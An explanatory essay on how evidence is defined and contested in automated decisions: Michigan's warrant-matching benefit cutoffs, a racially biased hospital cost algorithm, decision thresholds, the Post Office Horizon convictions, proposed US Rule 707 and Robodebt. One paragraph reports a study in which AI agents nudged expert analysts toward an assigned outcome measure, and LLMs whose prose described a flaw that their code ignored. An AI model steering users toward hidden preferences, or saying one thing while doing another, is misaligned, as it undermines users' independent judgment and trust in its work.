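# Who Decides What Counts as Evidence in Automated Decisions, and How Those Decisions Can Be Contested and Revised

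## How software comes to define evidence, and who sets each part

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, whether or not a person signs it. Welfare agencies stop benefits this way, insurers refuse to pay for treatment, employers sift applicants and online platforms close accounts. Some of the software is artificial intelligence, meaning a model that has learned patterns from past records, but much of it is ordinary code that compares two lists or applies a rule somebody wrote down. In both kinds, people decide in advance which facts the software will read, what it will look for in them, how it will sort people, and how much evidence is enough to act on. In court, judges and the law of evidence settle such questions openly, but in an automated decision the answers may be in a statute, a manual or a few lines of code, and the person affected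 may have no way to find out which.

### From a police list to a closed file

Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man who lived in Detroit with his mother Elaine, received $186 a month in food assistance in 2012. That December he got a notice that the payments would stop on February 1 because of a "criminal justice disqualification", although he had no criminal record. According to *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, Barry's brother had used Walter's name as an alias when arrested some 25 years earlier. A 1989 felony warrant in that name was still on file. Elaine took her son to the police, where an officer fingerprinted him and certified that he had no record, and on January 31 an administrative judge ordered the benefits to continue. In May the welfare department moved to cut him off again. His caseworker wrote that the warrant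 was still there and that "the worker had to follow procedure and close the case again."

The procedure used ordinary software and no AI. A program called the fugitive felon interface compared the department's list of people on assistance with the State Police's list of outstanding felony warrants. On a match, the department's eligibility system, Bridges, set the file to close, produced the notice and scheduled the end of payments. (The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Barry v. Corrigan*, the 2015 ruling that the Sixth Circuit upheld, dates the interface to January 2013, so Barry's first notice may have come about by some other route.)

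Michigan's legislature chose the data in a public 2011 statute that ordered the department and the police to build the comparison. It was less obvious that a correction would last only if it was made in the police database. The officer's statements did not lead to that correction. In September 2014, after two hearings, both of which Barry won, and a federal lawsuit, the officer checked again and found the name still in the system.

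The legislature also chose the target, the recorded quantity a system is built to predict or detect, which may differ from what the institution cares about. Federal law withholds food aid from people who are "fleeing to avoid prosecution" and whom the police are actively seeking. Fleeing involves intent, which databases don't record, so Michigan substituted "subject to arrest under an outstanding warrant". Both texts were public, but a reader had to compare them to notice the substitution. Michigan also had no authority to make it, because Congress had forbidden states to add eligibility standards and had told the Secretary of Agriculture to define "fleeing". The Secretary did not finish doing so until September 2015, and until then states devised their own definitions.

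Categories are the classes into which a system sorts people or facts. In this case the department wrote them in its eligibility manual, which for a time listed five types of criminal justice disqualification. None of the categories that the courts describe fits a man whose brother used his name. When the department wanted to restore Barry's payments, its staff placed an override in the system, and an administrative judge remarked that department policy did not provide for that either. Recipients could consult the manual if they worked out that "BEM 204" on the notice meant section 204 of the Bridges Eligibility Manual and could get a copy.

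A threshold is the score or degree of proof at which an institution acts. Here, one match was enough to close a file. This threshold is easy to overlook because nobody wrote it as a number.

The department also decided what went on the record. The notice did not identify the household member, the warrant, the charge or the police force. In an internal memo, the department instructed staff not to discuss a recipient's fugitive status and to send callers to the police, who could not always tell which warrant had caused the problem. The courts held that such a notice violated the constitutional right to due process because recipients had no basis for deciding whether to object or what to bring to a hearing.

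So a legislature set two of the parts, an agency set two more, and the threshold followed from what both had written. Courts could strike the arrangement down, but they became involved late. The people on the list had no say in any of it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that programmers also make policy when they have to turn a vague policy into code, and that people can then submit only evidence for which the software has a field. In one state system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

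The chapter distinguishes three forms of automation. In the first, which includes Barry's case, software applies rules that people wrote. In the second, it learns to imitate past human judgments, as when a program marks essays. In the third, it learns its own rules from data by predicting some outcome. There may then be no statute that sets out the rules, and most of what matters is decided when someone, often a vendor, picks the outcome to predict.

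### When the target is the evidence

The best-known demonstration concerns American hospitals. Health systems use commercial software to find patients for programs that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates in 2019, tools of this class covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published that year by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one such product. The researchers had data that outsiders seldom get, including the model's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records.

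The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to identify its sickest patients, but the model predicted which patients would have the highest medical costs the following year.

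The scores were fair when judged on cost but not when judged on health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores), but at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. About $1,800 a year less is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts spending accurately must understate Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

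They also trained three new models on the same records in the same way, changing only the target.

| Target | Share of all costs found in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions found there | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

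Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and none is bad at predicting the others. Developers cannot use accuracy to choose between them, because they have to pick a target before they can measure accuracy. The choice of target nearly doubles the number of Black patients at the front of the queue. It also changes what a patient's record is evidence of, so an untreated illness barely counts when the target is cost.

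The vendor had reasons to predict cost, since the programs exist partly to save money and spending is well recorded. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also scored them on predicting cost, so the whole industry had set this target, mostly by habit. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional validation would have passed this target. After Obermeyer and colleagues got in touch, the manufacturer reproduced the result on 3.7 million patients. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

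These findings cover scores from 2013 to 2015 and an experimental fix, so they don't show what the vendor sells now. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that more data does not necessarily fix a model that predicts a stand-in for the outcome of interest. Its main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, since it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. Yet adding neighbourhood to the model raises that person's predicted risk, because neighbourhood predicts arrest.

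Guerdan and Chancellor (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. When choosing what a model should predict, the interviewees considered validity alongside simplicity, predictability, portability and resources, and they would swap one target for another when the first proved hard to predict.

Developers increasingly use AI models, which may end up choosing what the software predicts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 language models on writing prediction code for child-welfare, healthcare and employment decisions. Past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a child may have done well because their case was investigated, and a model that ignores this will rate such children as low-risk. Without a hint, the first six models never accounted for this problem in the child-welfare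 or healthcare tasks, and five newer ones did so in 23% and 2% of responses respectively. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate reached 99–100%. Many of the answers written without a hint described the problem in words but ignored it in the code. It is doubtful that a person would catch this error. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which each expert analyst's AI agent was randomly assigned an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure.

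### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science have long argued that setting the threshold is not purely technical because it requires a value judgment. Rudner (1953) reasoned in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this judgment depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such errors, and the value judgments it requires, inductive risk.

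The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that experts should report probabilities and let others decide which hypotheses to accept. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. I would not rely much on that argument, and automated decisions don't require it, because an agency must either pay or not pay.

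Jeffrey's division of labour suits a software vendor, who can say that the vendor is responsible for the score and the client for the cut-off. But *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of the chemical dioxin to argue that the consequences of error also matter within the research itself, for instance in deciding whether to record a tumour as malignant. Using cost to measure need is a choice of this kind, because it made one type of mistake more likely for one group of people before anyone had set a cut-off.

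For the threshold itself there is a simple formula. Suppose an agency suspects an overpayment and must decide whether to stop a benefit. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, C1 the cost of acting wrongly (stopping a benefit that was due) and C2 the cost of wrongly not acting (letting a real overpayment run), and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C2. Stopping is the better choice when

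(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If wrongly stopping a benefit is nine times as bad as missing an overpayment, the threshold for stopping it is an overpayment probability of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among ten people with a probability of exactly 0.9, stopping all ten benefits would on average catch nine overpayments and wrong one household, and by assumption those weigh the same. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving a production process in a factory, a case similar to Rudner's belt buckles.

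The formula also gives the relative costs that a threshold implies. At a threshold of t, C1 is t / (1 − t) times C2, so an agency that acts at 0.5 behaves as if a household's lost food money were no worse than a missed overpayment. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call this reverse engineering. It shows the values a threshold implies but not people's motives, because they also set thresholds out of convenience or inertia. Setting a threshold with the formula still requires someone to supply both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that omit one of them, and the correct answer is to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. An agency that has never put a weight on a wrongful stop is missing a cost too, but it decides anyway. It also has an incentive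 to give wrongful stops too little weight, because missed overpayments show up in its own budget and wrongful stops harm other people.

Kaivanto and Steel also warn about base rates, meaning how common the thing being detected is. For example, a hypothetical program flags 95% of the people an agency has overpaid and 1% of everyone else. If one recipient in ten has been overpaid, about 91% of the flags are right, and a threshold of 0.9 allows the agency to act on a flag alone. If one in a thousand has been overpaid, about 9% of the same program's flags are right, which is well below the threshold.

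All of this assumes that someone knows p, but often nobody does. Not knowing how often a warrant match picks out the wrong person is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more or better evidence. Waiting for better evidence can then be valuable in itself, but the evidence has to be of the right kind. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) shows that when two explanations predict the same records, no quantity of those records can tell them apart. For example, it took laboratory results and diagnoses to reveal that insurance bills understated Black patients' needs, and more bills would not have revealed it.

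### What each kind of check can find

To contest a decision is to challenge it with reasons or evidence before someone who can change it. By this definition, Barry contested the loss of his food aid at his hearing, not during his visits to the police, who could certify his identity but could not restore the aid.

That hearing was an appeal, a formal procedure for contesting one decision. Appeals are good at bringing in facts about one person that the software never had, such as a set of fingerprints, but they reveal nothing about people who do not appeal. Two of Barry's fellow plaintiffs never asked for a hearing: Donitha Copeland, whose identity had been stolen, and Kenneth Anderson, who needed oxygen around the clock. For the same reason, the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, does not measure how many decisions overall are wrong. If ten people in a thousand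 appeal and eight win, the overturn rate is 80%, but the other 990 decisions could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

An audit examines how a system behaves over many decisions, whether or not anyone complained. Obermeyer and colleagues' audit found a problem that no single patient could have brought to a hearing, because one score doesn't show that other people with the same score are healthier. Doctors can't easily see such patterns either, because they see a tool's results one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent test. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

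Audits are also limited by what the auditor chooses to test. An audit of the hospital algorithm that looked only at cost would have found no problem. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, complains that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but that none, as far as Narayanan knows, has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance at all. An audit does not correct individual decisions either. Narayanan treats the lack of explanation and appeal as a separate cause of harm that testing at the design stage does not address.

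Human review is a person's reconsideration of an automated decision, with the information and the authority to depart from it. Barry's caseworker looked at the file but closed it because procedure required that, so this was not human review. A reviewer with both information and authority can notice, as software cannot, that a fact with no field of its own (the missing foot) settles the matter. In practice, reviewers may correct little. In the hospital study, doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the sickest among them, according to a model that predicted chronic conditions, would have given 26.9%.

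### What a successful challenge can change

Finding an error leaves open how much to undo. A revisable decision is one made so that people can correct it, and reverse its effects as far as possible, when new evidence arrives. A successful challenge can change four things, the levels of revision:

1. **The single case.** Barry won his at the hearing in January 2013. The department reopened the matter less than four months later, because the warrant and the matching rule were both still in place.
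2. **All similar past cases.** Barry's lawsuit became a class action for about 20,000 people, with an estimated $60 million in back benefits at stake, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* (2023), an account by the civil-liberties group that helped bring it. In January 2017 the department sent notices to roughly 18,200 of them. The ACLU of Michigan lists one form for a lump-sum payment and another for a refusal.
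3. **The rule or model.** In 2015 the district court barred the state from disqualifying people automatically on the strength of a warrant alone. Swapping the target in the hospital algorithm was a change at this level too.
4. **The categories themselves.** The federal rule of September 2015 redefined a fleeing felon. Under its main test there must be a felony warrant, the person must know of it or have had reason to expect it, the person must have done something to avoid arrest, and the police must be actively looking.

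A change at one level does not bring about change at the others. The government had proposed the new federal definition in 2011, so it did not result from Barry's lawsuit, and it did not get anyone repaid. Michigan's statute still had its old wording when the Sixth Circuit ruled a year after the federal change. The hospital study led the manufacturer to work on a better model, but it does not report any review of the patients whom the old scores had already passed over.

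## Who must prove that a computer was right: the Post Office convictions

When a prosecutor relies on a computer record, English criminal courts presume that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, much as Michigan's welfare department treated its warrant list as correct until someone showed otherwise. The presumption puts the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce the evidence that settles a disputed fact, on the defendant. A defendant who has no evidence of a fault loses on that point.

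Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences on evidence from Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches. Many were sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, used no AI, and it sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist.

### The rule before 2000, and who wanted it gone

Until 2000, the prosecutor had to show that computer evidence was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced statement out of evidence unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

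In practice this was easier than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1992) the evidence was a shop's till rolls, and a store detective with no technical training vouched for the till. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted her evidence and said that a witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do, and could say that it was doing it, would nearly always be enough. *DPP v McKeown* (1997) concerned a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong. The Lords held that section 69 required only that the machine had properly handled the information it received, and left the truth of the result to the magistrates or jury. Christie (2023) concludes in *The Law Commission and section 69* that *Shephard* had already made the section useless as a safeguard.

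The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reforms, consulted on section 69 in 1995. The Post Office (1995) replied in July that the section was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". It asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order, which the defence could challenge. In a second letter in October, it explained that the sub-postmaster was often the only person who used the branch computer, and so often the only person who could give the evidence that section 69 required. Without a confession or other direct evidence, it said, it might be unable to prove its case. The tax authority, the telephone company BT, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) and the Department of Trade and Industry also asked for repeal without replacement, according to Christie.

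The Law Commission recommended exactly that in 1997. It gave five reasons:

1. Section 69 missed the main cause of error, which was people entering wrong data.
2. Advancing technology made the section harder to comply with.
3. A party holding someone else's printout could not vouch for the computer that made it.
4. The section applied to printouts but not to experts who relied on computers.
5. A lower court had read the section too strictly in *McKeown* (the House of Lords had dealt with this one before the report came out).

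Christie checked the sources behind the first three. For the first and third, the Commission cited only Colin Tapper, an Oxford professor of computer law. Tapper wrote that most computer error is either obvious or comes from bad input while arguing that a different statute, on civil cases, was too lax. His passage about people who cannot vouch for a printout was also about civil cases, and in the same article he called the position in criminal cases "satisfactory". Christie reports that two of the three main experts the Commission cited have since confirmed that it misrepresented them. This undermines the Commission's reasoning but does not prove that repeal was a mistake, a question Christie's article does not address.

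In the House of Lords, the minister, Lord Williams of Mostyn, spoke of the burden on businesses that had to provide certificates and send staff to court. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, also shows him repeating the Commission's view that the law served no useful purpose. Section 60 of the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* repealed it. According to the official notes to the Act, courts would then presume that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it might not have been, in which case the party relying on the computer would have to prove that it had.

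### How the presumption worked against a sub-postmaster

In principle this rule was mild, because a defendant needed only enough evidence to raise the question of whether the computer was right. In practice, sub-postmasters struggled to get any such evidence.

The trouble began when Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, for which the sub-postmaster was liable. One bug, the "receipts and payments mismatch", arose when users took certain legitimate steps to clear a discrepancy. The branch's screen then showed a balanced account while the central system recorded a debt. Christie points out that users could not have detected this, because everything they could see was in order.

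The Post Office then investigated, and it could prosecute without going through the police or the CPS. In court, it used the Horizon record to prove that money was missing. Under the presumption, the court treated that record as correct unless the sub-postmaster produced evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, bug reports and records of code changes that could show one. The sub-postmaster had a terminal and perhaps some printouts. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* observes that sub-postmasters generally lacked the technical and accounting knowledge to find a fault from these. A vendor may also claim that its code is a trade secret, which has been an obstacle in American disputes over scoring software.

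Prosecutors have a statutory duty to disclose material that helps the defence, but the Post Office did not disclose what it should have. Without evidence to rebut the presumption that the computer was right, the court accepted the shortfall as real, and the sub-postmaster had to explain where the money went. A criminal defendant does not normally have to prove anything, but the sub-postmaster had to disprove the shortfall, the fact that mattered most.

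Seema Misra, one of the sub-postmasters, was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, described her case to the Lords in February 2026, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

The presumption also has a statistical problem. Computers usually work, as it assumes, but a court sees only the cases in which the computer reported something alarming. Suppose that 10,000 branches each draw up a monthly account, or 120,000 accounts a year, and that the software invents a shortfall in one account in 10,000. It is then right 99.99% of the time and still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* puts convictions of sub-postmasters and their staff in the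 years before Horizon at an average of six a year. If there were also six real thefts a year, two-thirds of the shortfalls in this example would be false. The branch numbers and the error rate are invented, but nobody in the courtroom knew the real error rate. The presumption resolved this epistemic uncertainty in favour of the Post Office, which could have reduced it.

### How far the corrections went

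The first major successful challenge to Horizon came in a civil court, where around 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon contained bugs that could and did cause false shortfalls. The claimants had obtained evidence that defendants in the criminal trials had not, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. A civil court cannot quash a criminal conviction, so *Bates* did not itself reach any of the four levels of revision for the people convicted. It was in effect an audit of Horizon, and the later corrections relied on it.

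In June 2020 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends suspected miscarriages of justice back to the courts, was referring a group of sub-postmasters' cases to the Court of Appeal, the largest group referral in its history. Southwark Crown Court quashed the first six convictions in December 2020, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more the following April, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. Although the Court of Appeal heard many cases together, it decided each one separately, according to whether the prosecution had depended on Horizon. It dismissed three appeals because the prosecutions had not.

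At that pace, hundreds of people would have had to come forward, and many might never have done so. In January 2024 a television drama made the scandal a national controversy, and that May Parliament passed an Act that quashed the remaining Horizon convictions together, without individual appeals. The Act overturned around 900 convictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. This was revision at the second level, which covers all similar past cases. Parliament judged the Act worthwhile even though it would also clear anyone who really had stolen money, since nobody examined the evidence against each person.

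Even so, it was slow to reach people. Lord Beamish, another long-standing campaigner, told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998. The letter overturning her conviction arrived in February 2026. By then she had lost a thriving business, and she and her husband were living in a small council house in the same village, where people still thought of her as the woman who stole from the Post Office.

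The Act also used the name of the software to define which cases were similar. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which Lord Beamish said also miscalculated. Capture convictions still have to go through the courts one at a time. By May 2026 the Review Commission had referred three pre-Horizon cases, two involving Capture and one involving a payment terminal, and was reviewing about 30 more. One of the three appellants had already died. The Post Office said it would contest all three appeals, though its chairman had told MPs in January that legislation should overturn such convictions in one go.

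None of this touched the third level, the rule itself. An English court today starts from the same presumption that it applied to Horizon.

### Was the presumption to blame?

Elkington (2024), in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, argues that proper disclosure would have prevented the convictions without any change to the presumption, because the defence could then have tested Horizon's reliability at trial. Elkington thinks Section 69 was too easy to satisfy to have made much difference, and prefers criminal penalties for prosecutors who fail to disclose evidence and a warning to juries about digital evidence, like the one judges already give about eyewitness identification.

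This view has considerable merit. In *Hamilton* the Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure. A document in the evidence of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), the public inquiry into the scandal, also argues that disclosing the known flaws would almost certainly have undermined every prosecution.

Section 69 did not reliably protect people from faulty accounting software. Lord Beamish told the story of the Northumberland postmistress in support of bringing the section back, but it was still in force when the Post Office prosecuted her. The Capture system also dates from before the repeal. Convictions rose from six a year to more than 50, but Horizon and the repeal arrived at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed to the rise.

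The Post Office's letter of October 1995 is evidence on the other side. Its lawyers knew about *Shephard*, or should have, and they still expected section 69 to defeat some prosecutions of sub-postmasters. But they were worried about stand-alone computers that only the accused had used. Horizon was a network with a central system, so the Post Office could probably have found an employee of its own or of Fujitsu to say that it was working. I doubt that section 69, as the courts had come to read it, would have prevented most of the convictions.

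Elkington's argument is weaker against a stricter duty than section 69. A duty to disclose covers only records that exist and that the prosecutor looks for. It doesn't cover a fault that nobody has recorded, and it gives the prosecutor no reason to investigate. A duty to prove reliability does, because a prosecutor who has not investigated will lose. The presumption also made disclosure far more important, because a defendant who must produce evidence of a fault, and can get it only from the prosecutor, has no defence if the prosecutor does not disclose it.

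Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, find that neither section 69 nor the presumption fits the way software behaves, because both treat a computer as either working or broken. Large programs always contain faults, and most of the time these do no harm, so a witness can honestly say that a system works properly while it is showing a debt that does not exist in some branch. Christie quotes the same group's more useful definition, in which reliability is an estimate of the chance of failure over a given period, with a stated level of confidence. A prosecutor held to that standard would have had to present error rates in court and explain how they were known.

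### What ministers have done

The government objects to a duty of proof because of the work it would create. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut. It noted that digital material now appears in many prosecutions, from fraud and rape to driving offences, and that section 69, if it were restored unchanged, could cover text messages and social media posts.

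The Ministry proposed that any new rule should cover evidence that software generates, including the output of accounting systems like Horizon, automated fraud detection and AI. It would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as messages, photographs, data extracted from phones and breathalyser readouts. This would revise the categories themselves, the fourth level, since English law at present has one rule for all computers. The distinction is hard to maintain, because a breathalyser calculates its reading with software, and the leading case on section 69 concerned a breath-testing machine with a faulty clock. Elkington thinks that exempting some types of digital evidence from the presumption would be unworkable.

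A year later, on 11 February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti tried to reinstate section 69 by moving Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill in the Lords. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, the minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but warned that so broad an amendment could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill", because routine items would need proof, including GP records, vehicle-licensing printouts and the police's own records of previous convictions. She saw "a very different case" for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. When pressed for a commitment before the bill's next stage, she said only that she was listening, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

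On 10 March Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version, Amendment 21, which dealt with the cost differently. It would have abolished the presumption but let computer evidence in if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages and GP records would have been admitted because nobody would have challenged them. The cost of such a rule depends on the number of disputed records, which must be a small fraction of the total.

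It would also have left judges to decide which challenges were reasonable. A sub-postmaster who says "I didn't take it, so the computer must be wrong" has made a challenge, but a judge might not call it reasonable without a bug report to support it. Lord Beamish recalled reading the transcript of a case from the Capture years in which June Tooby, who was representing herself, told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why. The judge dismissed the idea out of hand. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in the March debate how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence against them.

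The warning of a standstill also looks overstated when compared with practice abroad. Lord Arbuthnot reported a letter in which the minister herself described foreign rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said these countries are much more restrictive, and their courts still function. The comparison is brief and second-hand, though, and these strict rules may be applied as loosely as section 69 came to be.

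The minister's promise was less clear than her refusal. After meeting her, Arbuthnot had the impression that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than the statute. Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 on that understanding, saying that "the devil will be in the detail of the rules" and of the guidance to prosecutors, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill became law without the amendment, as the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, which appeared on 8 May. It is unclear whether the promised rules have followed. In September 2026, seventeen months after the call for evidence closed, the Ministry was still saying on its page that a summary of the responses would appear "in due course".

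Procedural rules could help, for example by making prosecutors state early on what is known about a system's faults. But such rules would leave the presumption itself in place, and Arbuthnot called it an "absurdity" for the law to keep treating computer records as reliable when everyone knows how often they are wrong.

### The American draft

In the United States, the federal courts' rule-makers have been working on the same problem with AI in mind. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party calling an expert witness must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A party could try to avoid these requirements by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply them to that output too. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*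 gives an early wording, under which the court must find that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness meets Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence from a human witness would come under that rule. The output of "basic scientific instruments" is exempt.

The burden falls on whoever offers the evidence, as it did under section 69, but the test is much stricter. A store detective who says the machine was working would not satisfy it.

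The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts these rules, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Much of the criticism concerned scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objected that "machine" was undefined and that, read literally, the rule would cover an ordinary computer printout. Baroness Levitt made much the same complaint about text messages. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also called the rule overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In testimony collected in the Committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), the lawyer Thomas Allman called the draft premature because the problem might not exist. Allman preferred a separate rule that would presume black-box evidence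 inadmissible unless there was good cause to admit it, the reverse of the English presumption.

The criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) objected even though it wants strict rules. It feared that a rule about machine evidence without an expert would legitimise such evidence, teaching prosecutors that they can do without a witness and depriving defendants of the chance to cross-examine one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who supports the rule, replied that "the status quo already allows this". If Roth is right, the rule can only add a hurdle. It might also make lawyers more willing to offer such evidence, but neither side had figures on this. Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would deal with the printout problem.

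In May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the committee above it sent the draft back for revision and further study. The Advisory Committee then arranged a conference with technical experts and practitioners for its meeting on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

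Even if Rule 707 had been in force, it might not have helped a sub-postmaster. It applies to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, such as a program's finding that two voices match. A branch balance is a sum, and a court could easily treat it as an ordinary business record. The British proposal is vague about breathalysers, but it names Horizon as the sort of system it would cover.

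## When a data match replaces proof of income: Robodebt and South Africa's relief grant

Sub-postmasters had to disprove a computer's figures because English law presumed the computer was right. Australian law made no such presumption about welfare debts, and the government was supposed to have evidence of a debt before collecting it. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, it collected debts without that evidence, relying on a calculation instead. South Africa's government, by contrast, wrote its rule into regulations, which allowed software to refuse a poor person a monthly grant because of a bank deposit and barred the applicant from bringing new evidence to the appeal.

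Neither system needed AI. Australia's divided a year's pay by the number of fortnights, and South Africa's searched lists of names and added up deposits. The court judgment on the South African system describes nothing more complicated than those searches and sums, although The Conversation's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) treats the case as one about AI.

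### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine their benefit for that fortnight. But the tax office receives annual totals from employers. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the government adopted a proposal by the Department of Human Services in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The department compared the tax office's totals with the earnings people had reported.

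An annual total does not show when someone earned the money, so the department used income averaging, which spreads the total evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and nobody receives it for a fortnight in which they earn A$1,100 or more.

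| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned, per fortnight | A$2,600 | A$0 | A$33,800 |
| What averaging assigns her, per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$1,300 | A$33,800 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$550 a fortnight | A$7,150 |
| Benefit due to her, according to averaging | none | none | A$0 |

The department would have claimed that she owed A$7,150, although she received exactly what the law entitled her to. A man who earned a steady A$1,300 every fortnight, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and reported no earnings would owe A$7,150. The tax office and the benefit system would hold identical figures for both people, so the department could not tell which of them had a debt without payslips or bank statements.

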